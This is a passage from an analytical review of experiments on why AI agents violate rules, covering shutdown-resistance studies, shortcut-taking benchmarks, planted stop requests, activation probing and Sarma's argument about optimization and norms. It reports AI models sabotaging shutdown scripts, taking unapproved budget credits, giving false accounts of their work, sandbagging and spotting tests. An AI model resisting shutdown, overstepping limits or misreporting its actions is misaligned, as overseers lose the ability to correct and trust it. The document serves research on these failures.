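Voting removes errors that vary from run to run, but not those that most runs share. Since it barely helped here, much of the error must have been consistent. Mehta found that 61 percent of Claude's errors fell on questions where it followed at most two different action sequences, compared with 25 percent of Llama's. He thinks an early wrong step commits the agent to a wrong path. His result counts against assuming that better models fail more randomly, though it doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, who found inconsistency mainly in long tasks.

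Among the hardest questions that agents answered consistently but "wrongly", about 30 percent of the answers were right and differed from the official answer only in form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". A marking error like this looks like a consistent fault in the model. Hägele and colleagues' calculations also assume that the answer key has no mistakes.

Newer models can still be unreliable in longer work. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, 28 percent of model-task pairs produced both a success and a failure within three attempts. A Gemini model had such mixed results on 33 of 85 tasks, and OpenAI's Astra on only 8. These counts don't measure error-incoherence, because a model that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails will rarely have mixed results.

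### Consistent defects and intermittent motives

A consistent failure needn't come from a motive. RobertM objects that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a propensity, and that a broken model giving the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken model. Another member of the team concedes that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured.

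This can happen in the forbidden-file example. Suppose that 40 percent of a coding agent's jobs run long enough to trigger compaction, and that the summary always drops the warning about schema.sql. If the agent edits the file in all of those jobs and in no others, its error-incoherence is 0. That score would not be a sign of a hidden goal, since the agent could not see the rule when it edited the file.

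Real agents also repeat mistakes that serve no obvious purpose. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulated job in which agents had to find lights and suitable stands. In all three rounds of testing, OpenAI's Sol gave up looking for lights in one version of the job and improvised stands in another. It had also improvised stands in 14 of 16 trials in an earlier simulator with different code. The paper reasonably concludes that the failures come from the agent rather than from one simulator, but it is unclear whether the agent lacked persistence, practical knowledge or any inclination to keep looking.

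*ProbeAgent* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a general procedure. It takes an error from one task and builds sibling tasks that differ in their details but allow the same error. If the error recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings, with at least three tested, the procedure attributes it to the agent's behaviour. This is a better guide than repeating one task because a motive should carry over to new situations, although a gap in the agent's knowledge should too.

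Whether a failure counts as consistent also depends on how much detail the description includes. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models repeatedly on 19 tasks that required tools. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order, with an average agreement of 0.87 out of 1, but agreement on the inputs they gave those tools was only 0.69. An agent might break a rule against editing schema.sql in every run but write a different change each time. The violation would be completely consistent, even though comparing the edited text would suggest that the agent was behaving erratically.

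Motives can produce inconsistent behaviour. An agent may cut corners only when it notices an opportunity, and what it notices can vary from run to run. Some goals require randomness. A player who wants to win at rock-paper-scissors should vary her moves, and a saboteur who fears detection may act only occasionally. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a scheming model would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That holds if the model schemes during the test, but if it behaved perfectly whenever someone might be watching, there would be no errors to divide into bias and variance.

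An average across scenarios doesn't show whether an agent misbehaves at random or consistently in particular scenarios. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests for harmful behaviour when an agent faces a threat, an opportunity or both. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved at an average rate of 54.6 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. If Gemini had a 54.6 percent chance of misbehaving in every scenario, its error-incoherence would be about 0.45. If it always misbehaved in just over half of the scenarios and never in the rest, the figure would be 0. A motive could produce either pattern, since it might be weak everywhere or strong only in certain conditions.

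The tasks Hägele and colleagues used also leave out the conflicts in which a competing motive is most likely. For example, a model answering a science question has no reason to break a user's rule in order to finish. The researchers subdivide bias into a model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe their tasks involved little of the second kind, but warn that it could come to dominate as models improve. A coding agent that learned to pass tests by any means would show this second kind of bias, and might well make the same error every time.

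### Do models have stable preferences?

Explaining a violation by a motive assumes that the model has preferences stable enough to influence what it does. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that large models have such preferences. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving money or saving a life, and checked whether the choices fitted a single ranking. Larger models less often made contradictory choices, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. In open-ended questions, they also more often chose the outcome their earlier choices had ranked highest.

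To allow for inconsistent answers, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference in value into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that a model values keeping a rule 0.25 points above finishing the task, and that the square root in the formula equals 1. It would then keep the rule in 60 percent of trials and break it in 40 percent, at random, in every situation. This is exactly how the erratic agent behaves. Its error-incoherence is 0.6, although its values never change.

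The formula describes the choices but doesn't explain where their randomness comes from. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent. Pooling is a reasonable way to remove a known bias, but it can also make a model look more settled than its individual answers are. The questions also required the model to choose, and from such choices the researchers inferred that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A model that regards the two as equal but leans slightly one way when forced to choose could wrongly appear to have strong views.

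Models' stated opinions do change with the format and wording of the questions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a popular questionnaire about political views. Their answers differed substantially when they didn't have to pick one of the listed options, and changed when the statements were reworded. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found similar instability in tests of models' cultural values. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed set of opinions that any reasonable questionnaire would reveal, and fit better with the weaker claim that a model has fairly regular preferences within one way of asking.

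In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same safety question about being disconnected, and it switched between the two possible answers in almost every sample. They picked this question because its answers varied more than those to nearly any other, so it isn't typical. Still, one answer alone wouldn't be enough to predict how Sonnet 4 would act when someone tried to shut it down.

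Even when a model answers consistently, its answers may not predict its actions. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that models endorsed with the actions they chose in matching scenarios, and often found a mismatch. The models chose these actions by answering written questions, so the mismatch is between two kinds of statement. Evidence from agents that act is more direct but messier. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites the live deployment in which Ash promised to fall silent. Several agents in that deployment reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. Questions about honesty would probably not have revealed this. But the agents may have believed their reports, in which case the false reports are not evidence against a preference for honesty.

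A motive can explain a violation without being as general as the values that Mazeika and colleagues describe, as long as it is stable across the cases it is supposed to explain. In Lynch and colleagues' labelling task, for example, the judges' errors depended on the consequences of an honest label. That pattern is strong evidence of a preference in that task, whatever the same models might say in a questionnaire. *Propensity Inference* (2026) likewise found that unsanctioned behaviour became more common when agents faced a threat or a conflict between goals. This is evidence of a motive even if the agents didn't misbehave every time, because the rate changed with their reasons to misbehave.

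## How experiments can tell inability from unwillingness

Suppose a coding agent keeps its rules when it has plenty of time and breaks them when a deadline is close. It may want to meet the deadline more than it wants to keep the rules, or deadlines may make it careless. A complete log of its behaviour would fit both explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the log would also fit much stranger explanations, and that no amount of further observation would rule them out.

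### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann were studying how a machine could learn what people want by observing them. They describe a person in two parts. The reward function R scores every action in every situation, and the planner p turns those scores into behaviour. All of the person's skill, biases and lapses belong to the planner. Together the two parts produce the policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation:

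p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out p and R. The coding agent's policy has two entries, which are to keep the rule on quiet days and to break it near a deadline. Every row of this table produces exactly that policy:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest score | 1 point for keeping the rule on quiet days, 1 point for breaking it near a deadline |
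| Always takes the action with the lowest score | The same points, but negative |
| Does the same thing whatever the scores are | 0 points for everything |
| Tries to score well but slips near a deadline | 1 point for keeping the rule on any day |

The first row describes a perfect planner with an odd goal, the third an agent with no goals, and the last a faulty planner with the goal the developer expected. Reversing both the planner and the goal in the last row gives a fifth explanation, in which the agent wants to break the rule but acts against that goal unless it is hurried.

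More data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. They also show that whatever a machine does based on its guess, some reward function fits everything it saw and makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself, because a short program can compute π from p and R. The explanations in the first three rows need hardly anything beyond π. For example, any behaviour can be explained as perfect planning for a reward that gives 1 point to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. The absurd explanations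 are therefore among the simplest available.

A sensible explanation has to contain more than an absurd one, because it must say which actions count as slips and how large each slip is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they offered for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these buyers would need the size of the effect for each good. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. The claim that sensible explanations must contain more is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their arguments for it mostly qualitative. The proof about the absurd explanations requires a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long.

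Yet people judge each other's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption is that a person who misses an achievable goal may not have wanted to miss it.

Experiments on AI agents need assumptions too. If an agent stops breaking a rule after a researcher adds a reminder, the result alone shows only that the agent's policy includes keeping the rule when reminded. It is evidence about why the agent broke the rule only if the reminder made the rule easier to use without changing the agent's goals. That assumption may be false, but it is narrow, and researchers can test it separately. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, researchers can also retrain an AI system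 or record its internal activity, which tells them something about how it produces its behaviour.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists eight changes a researcher can make and shows how each should affect the number of violations under three explanations, assuming that the change affects only what it is meant to affect.

| Change | The agent can't keep the rule in force | Another goal outweighs the rule | The agent misread the rule |
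|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the rule just before the action | Fewer violations | Little change | Little change if the wording is the same |
| Add load, same incentive | More violations | Little change | Little change |
| Add incentive, same load | Little change | More violations | Little change |
| Substitute a neutral rule of the same form | Similar rate | Different rate | Similar rate if equally vague |
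| Clarify the instruction | Little change | Little change | Violations stop |
| Train briefly on examples | Gradual improvement, mostly on practised rules | Quick improvement that carries over to other rules | Quick improvement on this rule |
| Change the network design, same training | Different rate if the design is at fault | Little change | Little change |
| Read the activations at the moment of violation | Rule missing, or present with little effect | Rule present and competing with the goal | A wrong version of the rule present |

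The forked recall test should come before all of these, because an agent that can no longer recall the rule can neither apply it nor weigh it against anything else.

Gamage combined the second and fourth changes. His formatting rules were neutral, and he asked for the same incident report at every depth, so the incentive to use bullet points stayed about the same while the context grew. After each report, he asked a question about timestamps to check that the model could still reason. Mistral's growing use of bullet points is therefore good evidence of weak control, at least for rules the model has no particular reason to care about.

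Incentive and load are hard to separate in practice because a message about a deadline also adds text to the context, and a broken tool fills it with errors. Jiang and Tang's pressure comparison has this problem. Padding the low-pressure version with harmless messages of the same length would partly fix it.

The seventh change takes the most compute because it requires training two networks from scratch on the same data. Comparing existing models can't replace this, since they differ in training as well as design.

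### When neither cause is enough

Varying load and incentive together can reveal something that varying each alone would miss. Suppose that an agent does the same job in four conditions and breaks its rule at these invented rates:

| Violations (%) | Low incentive | High incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Low load | 5 | 15 |
| High load | 10 | 60 |

Load alone adds 5 points to the lowest rate, and incentive alone adds 10. If the two effects simply added up, the agent facing both would break the rule in 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 percent of runs. The actual rate is 60 percent, so the interaction is

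60 − 10 − 15 + 5 = 40 points

Neither cause alone explains the 60 percent. Perhaps load makes the agent less able to follow the rule, and a strong incentive can then override it.

Suppose two teams start from the worst condition and each test one repair. The first reduces the load, sees violations fall from 60 to 15 percent, and reports that 45 percentage points were structural. The second removes the incentive, sees violations fall from 60 to 10 percent, and reports that 50 points were motivational. Both repairs work, but the two estimates add up to 95 points when there were only 60 to explain, so the failures can't be divided into a structural share and a motivational share.

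The size of an interaction depends on whether we expect the separate effects to add or multiply. If they multiply, a cause that doubles the rate and one that triples it would together give 30 percent, still only half the observed rate. Measuring an interaction also takes many runs. With 100 runs in each condition, the margin of error on the 40-point interaction is about 14 points either way, and with 30 runs it is about 25.

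### Seven jobs with a shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) separated several possible causes in more realistic work. Ten models were given seven jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one job, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget had run short. The agent could scale the service down or request an extension, but it could also take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each model did eight versions of each job, three times each. A program checked the files and accounts afterwards, so the score didn't depend on what the agent said it had done.

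The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. The versions differed a lot:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut (%) |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9 |
| Same, with critical stakes | 1.9 |
| Vague policy on the shortcut | 6.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | 8.1 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6 |

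Telling the agents that success was critical had no effect, while blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 points. The agents responded much more to what would finish the job than to how urgently someone described it. They also almost never took a useless shortcut, which shows that usefulness guided them rather than habit or chance. But that comparison used a permitted shortcut, so it doesn't show that usefulness made them break a rule.

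The blocked version provides better evidence of rule-breaking, but it changes more than the incentive. An agent that keeps trying a blocked procedure accumulates failures and error messages, which add load. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also varied one factor at a time, so no version combined a blocked route with critical stakes. Stakes might have a large effect, but only when the sole permitted route is blocked.

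In 69 of the 83 clearest cases of agents taking a shortcut, the agent had opened the policy or a document that stated the limit before it acted. When the budget fell 500 credits short and the official route was blocked, the model GLM-5.1 took the credits and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models repeated the three jobs that had the most violations. The official route was blocked, and they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes cut this to 4: a reminder of the policy, a statement of the limit in the prompt, and an approved way to report that the job was stuck. According to the table of predictions, the reminder's success suggests weak control, while the approved report's success suggests a competing goal. Either the failures needed both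 causes, or the agents also learned from the reminder how much the rule mattered. Eighteen runs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Shutdown resistance

Researchers have argued longer about why agents interfere with their own shutdown than about the cause of any other failure. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports this behaviour in experiments at Palisade Research. A model had to solve easy maths problems by running commands on a computer, and partway through it received a notice that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 modified or disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs so that it could finish the problems.

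Those runs had no rule against sabotaging the shutdown script. When Schlatter and colleagues then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, but three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the script.

Critics pointed out that the instructions conflicted, since a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't complete its task. Schlatter and colleagues tried four clearer prompts. When they told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", codex-mini still prevented it in 47 percent of runs. In the last prompt, they stated that the instruction had priority over any other. The clearer prompts reduced the sabotage, but OpenAI's models still often prevented the shutdown.

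In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) investigated a similar environment at Google DeepMind, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model requested problems one at a time, and the third came with a warning that the next request would shut the machine down. They counted the model as compliant only if it made that request immediately. Each rate comes from 1,000 runs.

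| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7 |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84 |
| Complying takes precedence over everything else | 100 |
| Same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100 |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown comes after the task | 100 |

Runs also counted as failures if Gemini submitted the answers early or looked at a file first, so the 7 percent doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93 percent. The final wording made two changes at once. It ranked the instructions, and it told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped using its tools in the belief that this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the failures in the second row were therefore misunderstandings.

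The last two rows are strong evidence against a wish to survive, at least in this setting. A model that valued its survival should have resisted more when it faced deletion, and finishing some maths problems shouldn't have made it willing to stop. The clarified wording also worked on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which avoided shutdown in 500 runs. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* was a one-week replication with o4-mini in Palisade's environment. It found resistance in about 15 of 100 runs with the original prompt and none with wording modelled on DeepMind's.

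Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the instructions were ambiguous, but ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. An agent that doesn't know which of two instructions takes priority still has to choose one, and o3 favoured the task. The sentence that ranked the instructions clarified what the user wanted, but it also made stopping count as the right result. Both a confused agent and one inclined to finish the task would respond to that change.

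A commenter on Schlatter and colleagues' post suspected that the models acted as if a hidden grader would score them at the end, as in training, and rewrote the prompt to give the model points for letting the shutdown happen. In 100 runs per model, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini avoided it once. The commenter had adjusted the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini, but not on o3. The new prompt also explained more clearly how to submit answers, so it removed some confusion as well as changing the incentive.

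The threat of deletion had different effects in the two sets of experiments. With a looser instruction, Schlatter and colleagues told the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again", and every model they tested resisted more. With the points prompt, a nearly identical line produced resistance in at most 2 runs out of 100. The threat seems to matter mainly when the instructions are looser, much as the incentive in the invented example mattered mainly under load. Schlatter and colleagues thought the models probably recognised the "only copy" story as fiction.

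In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one commenter argued that the model had seen that avoiding shutdown would help with its task but didn't find this reason strong enough to override a clear instruction. A co-author replied that a model which adopts the goal in its prompt is much easier to control than one which carries its own goal from task to task, since another sentence in the prompt can restrain it. The commenter thought the danger remained, because if nearly every goal gives an agent some reason to stay running, each new agent can work that out for itself.

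Clearer wording hasn't worked on every model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines Palisade's later results, in which a prompt urging compliance cut resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. The paper accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but treats most of the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether such findings support predictions that future systems will cause catastrophes.

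### Who sent the request

An agent that understands an instruction to stop may still doubt who sent it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to stop into recorded coding work and asked a model to respond. The recordings came from two public sets of programming tasks and from real developers' sessions. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a signature check to show whether the request came from its trusted operator. The request was the newest text in the context, so forgetting can't explain a failure to stop.

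They also ran the public tasks without a trusted operator or any way to check a signature. In a third test, they hid a stop request inside a file or query result that the agent read during its task, where the right response was to ignore it. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, one of the public sets:

| | Didn't stop, signature check available (%) | Didn't stop, no check (%) | Stopped for a planted request, no check (of 32) |
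|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Fable 5's refusals to stop look like caution. It seemed fairly resistant when it couldn't check the source of a request, but it also ignored nearly all the planted requests, and it always stopped when it could check. Gemini seemed obedient without a check, but its obedience was less useful because a line in a data file could stop it.

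The signature may not account for all of the improvement. In the runs with a check, the agents were also told that they had a trusted operator, and each request came with a short reminder that they could verify it. Qwen often called the request suspicious but seldom used the check, so its doubts may have been an excuse, or it may have handled the tool badly.

Biyani and colleagues' figures imply that in roughly 300 of the 63,000 runs with a check, about 0.5 percent, the agent had verified the request and still didn't comply. Kimi did this in one run and explained that its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Such cases look like unwillingness, but some are probably slips. In 18.5 percent of the non-compliant responses from the developers' sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

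Context length alone can't explain how the models' rates changed during sessions. If a growing context made it harder to comply, every model should have done worse as the sessions went on. DeepSeek did worse on the other public set, where its rate rose from 1.6 percent near the start to 6.1 percent near the end, and more of the responses near the end said that the task was nearly finished. But Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 21.6 to 2.9 percent, mostly because it voiced fewer suspicions.

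The test only measures what an agent does after a request arrives, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would get a perfect score.

### Reading and changing the activations

All of this evidence comes from what agents do and say. A network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each output, could help when behaviour doesn't settle a case. For the agent that edits schema.sql at step 60, a researcher could record activations from many runs with the rule in the context and from matched runs without it, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. Applied to the agent's activations just before the edit, the probe would estimate whether the network was still representing the rule.

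If the probe found no trace of the rule, the agent probably hadn't retrieved it, though the probe might have been reading the wrong activations. If the probe did find the rule, the agent could have either failed to apply it or overridden it. The next step would be to strengthen or weaken the activity that represents the rule and see whether the edit became rarer or more common. Repeating this with larger and smaller rewards for finishing would show whether a larger reward weakens the network's representation of the rule or leaves it intact but outweighs it.

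Published work is still far from doing this for rules that agents break in long tasks. Okcu and colleagues estimated an agent's beliefs from its activations, but those beliefs were about its position on a small grid. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) changes activations to steer how a very small model responds to questions about shutdown. It counts a preference for the answer KEEP as resembling self-preservation, but warns that such a preference doesn't demonstrate a motive or intention. Successfully steering the answer wouldn't demonstrate one either, because a change that makes a model accept shutdown might weaken a wish to continue, make the instruction more prominent, or favour one word over another.

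### Reasons that agents give

Asking an agent why it didn't follow an instruction is not a reliable substitute for experiments. When Schlatter and colleagues asked, some models copied out their instructions correctly and then reported doing the opposite. One model claimed that the developer had told it to override the shutdown. When the instruction to allow shutdown came from the user, models often said that they had ignored it because the developer's instructions ranked higher. But when the researchers moved the instruction into the developer's message, the models sabotaged the shutdown script more often. If the stated reason had been the real one, they should have done so less often, so they probably invented it afterwards.

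Agents can give false accounts even when they have broken no rule. In one of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' jobs, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the controls that would have shut down a costly training run, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them, although the rules in that version of the job permitted the change. Agents may also offer no justification at all, as in 52 percent of the non-compliant responses that Biyani and colleagues labelled on one of the two public sets of tasks.

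Jiang and Tang add that the same explanation can play different roles under different amounts of pressure. A researcher can still treat an agent's explanation as a hypothesis. Suppose an agent writes that it kept working because the task was nearly done. If that explanation is correct, the agent should stop more readily when the task has barely begun.

### Tests that agents recognise

Recognising a test can make an agent behave better or worse. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini suspected the shutdown notice might be the real puzzle in 33 percent of the non-compliant runs without a warning, and in 89 percent of those with a warning and an instruction to comply. One of them compares the situation to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking a key will end the game might assume that the announcement is part of the game. If Gemini saw it that way, it was trying to do what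 the researchers wanted but misunderstood what that was.

Counting the times an agent mentions a test gives only a lower limit on how often it suspects one, because it can suspect a test without writing that down. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 clear mentions in 1,680 runs, and the agent followed the rules in 10 of those.

Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to spot by using real developers' sessions. Two other models read the transcripts and estimated the probability that each was a test. For the developers' sessions, the average rose from 0.43 to 0.79 once the transcript included the shutdown exchange, compared with 0.95 or more for the public tasks. The same models gave genuine transcripts from ordinary use an average of 0.81, so 0.79 is weak evidence that the tests were easy to spot. But the agent under test may have noticed clues that these models missed.

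### Failing on purpose, and learning during the test

An agent that can keep a rule or do a task may perform badly on purpose, which looks the same as inability. Claude judges mislabelled transcripts in Lynch and colleagues' experiment, and they would have seemed unable to read the question if the experiment had not also tested them with the consequences of an honest label reversed. An agent that expected this check could make the same mistakes in both versions, and the comparison would then fail to reveal its unwillingness.

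Brief training is another way to look for a hidden ability. If a model fails a task but performs well after training on a few dozen correct examples, it may have been able to do the task all along. The training may instead have taught it the task, but this is less plausible when there are fewer examples and the skill is more complicated.

As a control, researchers could train a second copy of the model on the same number of examples of an unrelated task, to see how much training of any kind improves its behaviour. They could also train a model known to lack the ability, such as a smaller one from the same family, on the original examples. If that model improves just as much, the examples are teaching the skill, and the first model's improvement doesn't show whether it already had it.

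Testing on rules that the examples didn't cover also helps, though the result can be hard to interpret. Varshney and Yadav's 59 training steps helped less when the test included unfamiliar kinds of rule, which suggests that part of the gain came from practice. Teaching is less likely to explain Kutasov and colleagues' results, because their conversations about other people's dilemmas gave Claude no practice at working as an agent.

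## Whether a system trained by optimization can be bound by a rule

Changing the prompt, the scaffold or the training made most of the failures described so far rarer. Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that no amount of such changes could produce an agent that really keeps its commitments. In her view, a language model trained on human preferences can imitate an agent bound by norms but can't be one, even if it becomes more capable.

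Sarma distinguishes norms from rules. A rule lists what it forbids, so a developer can program it into a filter. A norm, such as not asserting anything without sufficient evidence, also applies to situations nobody listed in advance. She accepts that AI systems can follow rules. "Never edit schema.sql" looks like a rule, but the developer also wants the agent to leave the other team's database alone. The agent could alter that database without opening the file.

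### Sarma's argument

Her argument has five steps:

1. A norm binds a system only if the system treats some boundaries as ones it can't trade for anything else.
2. The system also needs a mechanism, outside its ordinary decision-making, that halts it when such a boundary is threatened.
3. Training on a single reward turns all values into amounts of one quantity, so any of them can be traded.
4. The trained system always produces the output with the highest score, so it never halts merely because continuing is forbidden.
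5. Such a system therefore meets neither requirement, and no norm can bind it.

The claim about trading rests on how preference training works. People compare a model's answers, and a second network learns to predict their judgments as a single number, called the reward. Further training then makes high-reward answers more likely. Accuracy, politeness and safety all have to count toward this number because the training method needs one quantity to improve. In Sarma's example, accuracy is worth 100 points, so the model sacrifices it as soon as doing so brings 101 points of user satisfaction. A heavier penalty for inaccuracy only increases the amount of user satisfaction needed to outweigh it.

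Sarma illustrates the halting mechanism with an aircraft in a storm whose instruments contradict each other. The autopilot keeps computing a course from meaningless readings, while the human pilot feels an alarm that overrides the calculation. Sarma thinks the alarm must work without reasoning, like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove, because a system whose reasoning has failed can't rely on that reasoning to notice the failure. A second reasoning process could check the first, but it would need a third to check it, and so on without end.

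If Sarma is right, an agent that edits the file to pass a test has a competing motive, but that motive can win only because of how the system is built. Training can give the rule more weight, but the agent will still weigh it against other considerations. She therefore describes a structural limit, which she attributes to optimization itself.

### Being trained on a reward and pursuing it

Sarma's argument applies to systems in which maximizing an objective determines every internal step and every output. She thinks preference-trained language models are systems of this kind, but that doesn't follow from how they are trained.

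The reward model, which predicted people's verdicts during training, ordinarily isn't running while an agent works. Even if the software always picks the most probable token, that token needn't be the one that would earn the most reward. Similarly, a learner driver whose instructor awards points for good braking may keep braking well without ever thinking about points again.

Training could still produce a model that works out what would score well and does it. One critic of the shutdown experiments suspected this. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular model does this, and the answer may differ between models.

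Sarma relies on the same distinction to answer the objection that her view would exclude humans. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and the brain also learns from reward. She replies that evolution built mechanisms that now run by their own logic, and that people don't calculate their reproductive success before they act. Some of these mechanisms, in the front of the brain, can override the response to a reward. But training also builds mechanisms that run without reference to the reward. It shapes a network's weights more directly than evolution shapes a brain, but that doesn't turn the finished network into a maximizer. If the argument doesn't apply to humans for this reason, it may not apply to trained networks either.

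### Can one score contain a boundary?

Even a system that did maximize a single score could follow a rule that no other gain could outweigh. Suppose a coding agent earns one point for each of 100 tests it passes and loses 101 points if it edits the forbidden file. Editing the file and passing every test scores −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets for leaving the file alone and passing none, so no number of passed tests can make the edit worthwhile. Sarma's example works only because she puts no upper limit on the points for user satisfaction.

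The agent may still trade the rule for reward when it is uncertain whether an action will alter the file. Suppose running a certain script has a 1 percent chance of altering it. The expected loss is 1.01 points, so the agent will run the script to pass two more tests. A larger penalty would rule out this gamble but allow one with a smaller risk. An infinite penalty, which Sarma dismisses as mathematically unstable, would forbid every action with any risk of altering the file, and the agent could hardly do anything.

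Developers could instead use a lexical ordering, which ranks plans first by whether they keep the rule and uses the tests only to break ties. Sarma objects that someone must decide when the first value is satisfied well enough to move on to the second, and that this threshold shows how much of the first value they would give up for the second. A yes-or-no rule needs no such threshold, because all the plans that keep it are exactly tied. Her objection does apply under uncertainty, when the developer has to decide how small a risk of breaking the rule counts as none. A constrained objective, which picks the best plan from a permitted set, also requires the developer to decide which risks to permit.

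But people accept such risks too. A driver who would never knowingly run someone over still drives to work, although she might hit a pedestrian on the way. If accepting a tiny risk of crossing a boundary shows that the boundary was never real, then almost no one has real boundaries.

### Almost no probability, at any price

A model's scores for possible next tokens become probabilities through the softmax function, which never gives exactly zero for a finite score. It can come very close. If breaking the rule scores 30 points below the only alternative, its probability is

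1 / (1 + e³⁰)

or about one in ten trillion. For most purposes, this is as good as a boundary.

The gap may shrink as the stakes rise. If each extra degree of urgency in the user's messages narrows it by 5 points, the agent breaks the rule in 0.7 percent of cases after five degrees and in half of them after six. If urgency doesn't affect the gap, no amount of it will make the agent more likely to break the rule. The mathematics of training doesn't require the gap to shrink under pressure, but it could easily do so in a model that has seen only mild pressure in training.

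In an experiment described earlier, the same model behaved in both ways. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a plain ban on uncertified vendors, but usually broke it when the prompt mentioned a modest fine and an unlikely audit. In that case, it treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. It might also break the plain ban if the stakes were higher.

### What counts as halting

A trained model can refuse, call a tool that ends the task, or ask a human what to do, so the claim that it never halts is hard to accept as it stands. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 always stopped when it could verify the request to stop. Sarma would reply that it stopped only because stopping had the highest score, not because continuing was impermissible.

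Her pilot example raises a similar difficulty. If the pilot switches off the autopilot in the middle of a storm, he still has to fly the plane some other way, so halting one process means choosing another action. An agent that stops to ask for help is also choosing an action.

The regress argument shows only that no monitor can guarantee its own soundness, and a monitor can be useful without that guarantee. Even an alarm that doesn't reason can fail. If an agent misses one violation in 100 and an independent monitor also misses one in 100, both will miss about one violation in 10,000.

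A scaffold can easily contain such an alarm, for example a program that blocks any command that would write to schema.sql. Sarma calls this external management and says the need for it confirms her view. But the scaffold is part of what makes the model an agent, so it isn't obvious why a check in the scaffold is external. In an appendix, she allows that a system with a separate component of this kind might qualify, depending on its design.

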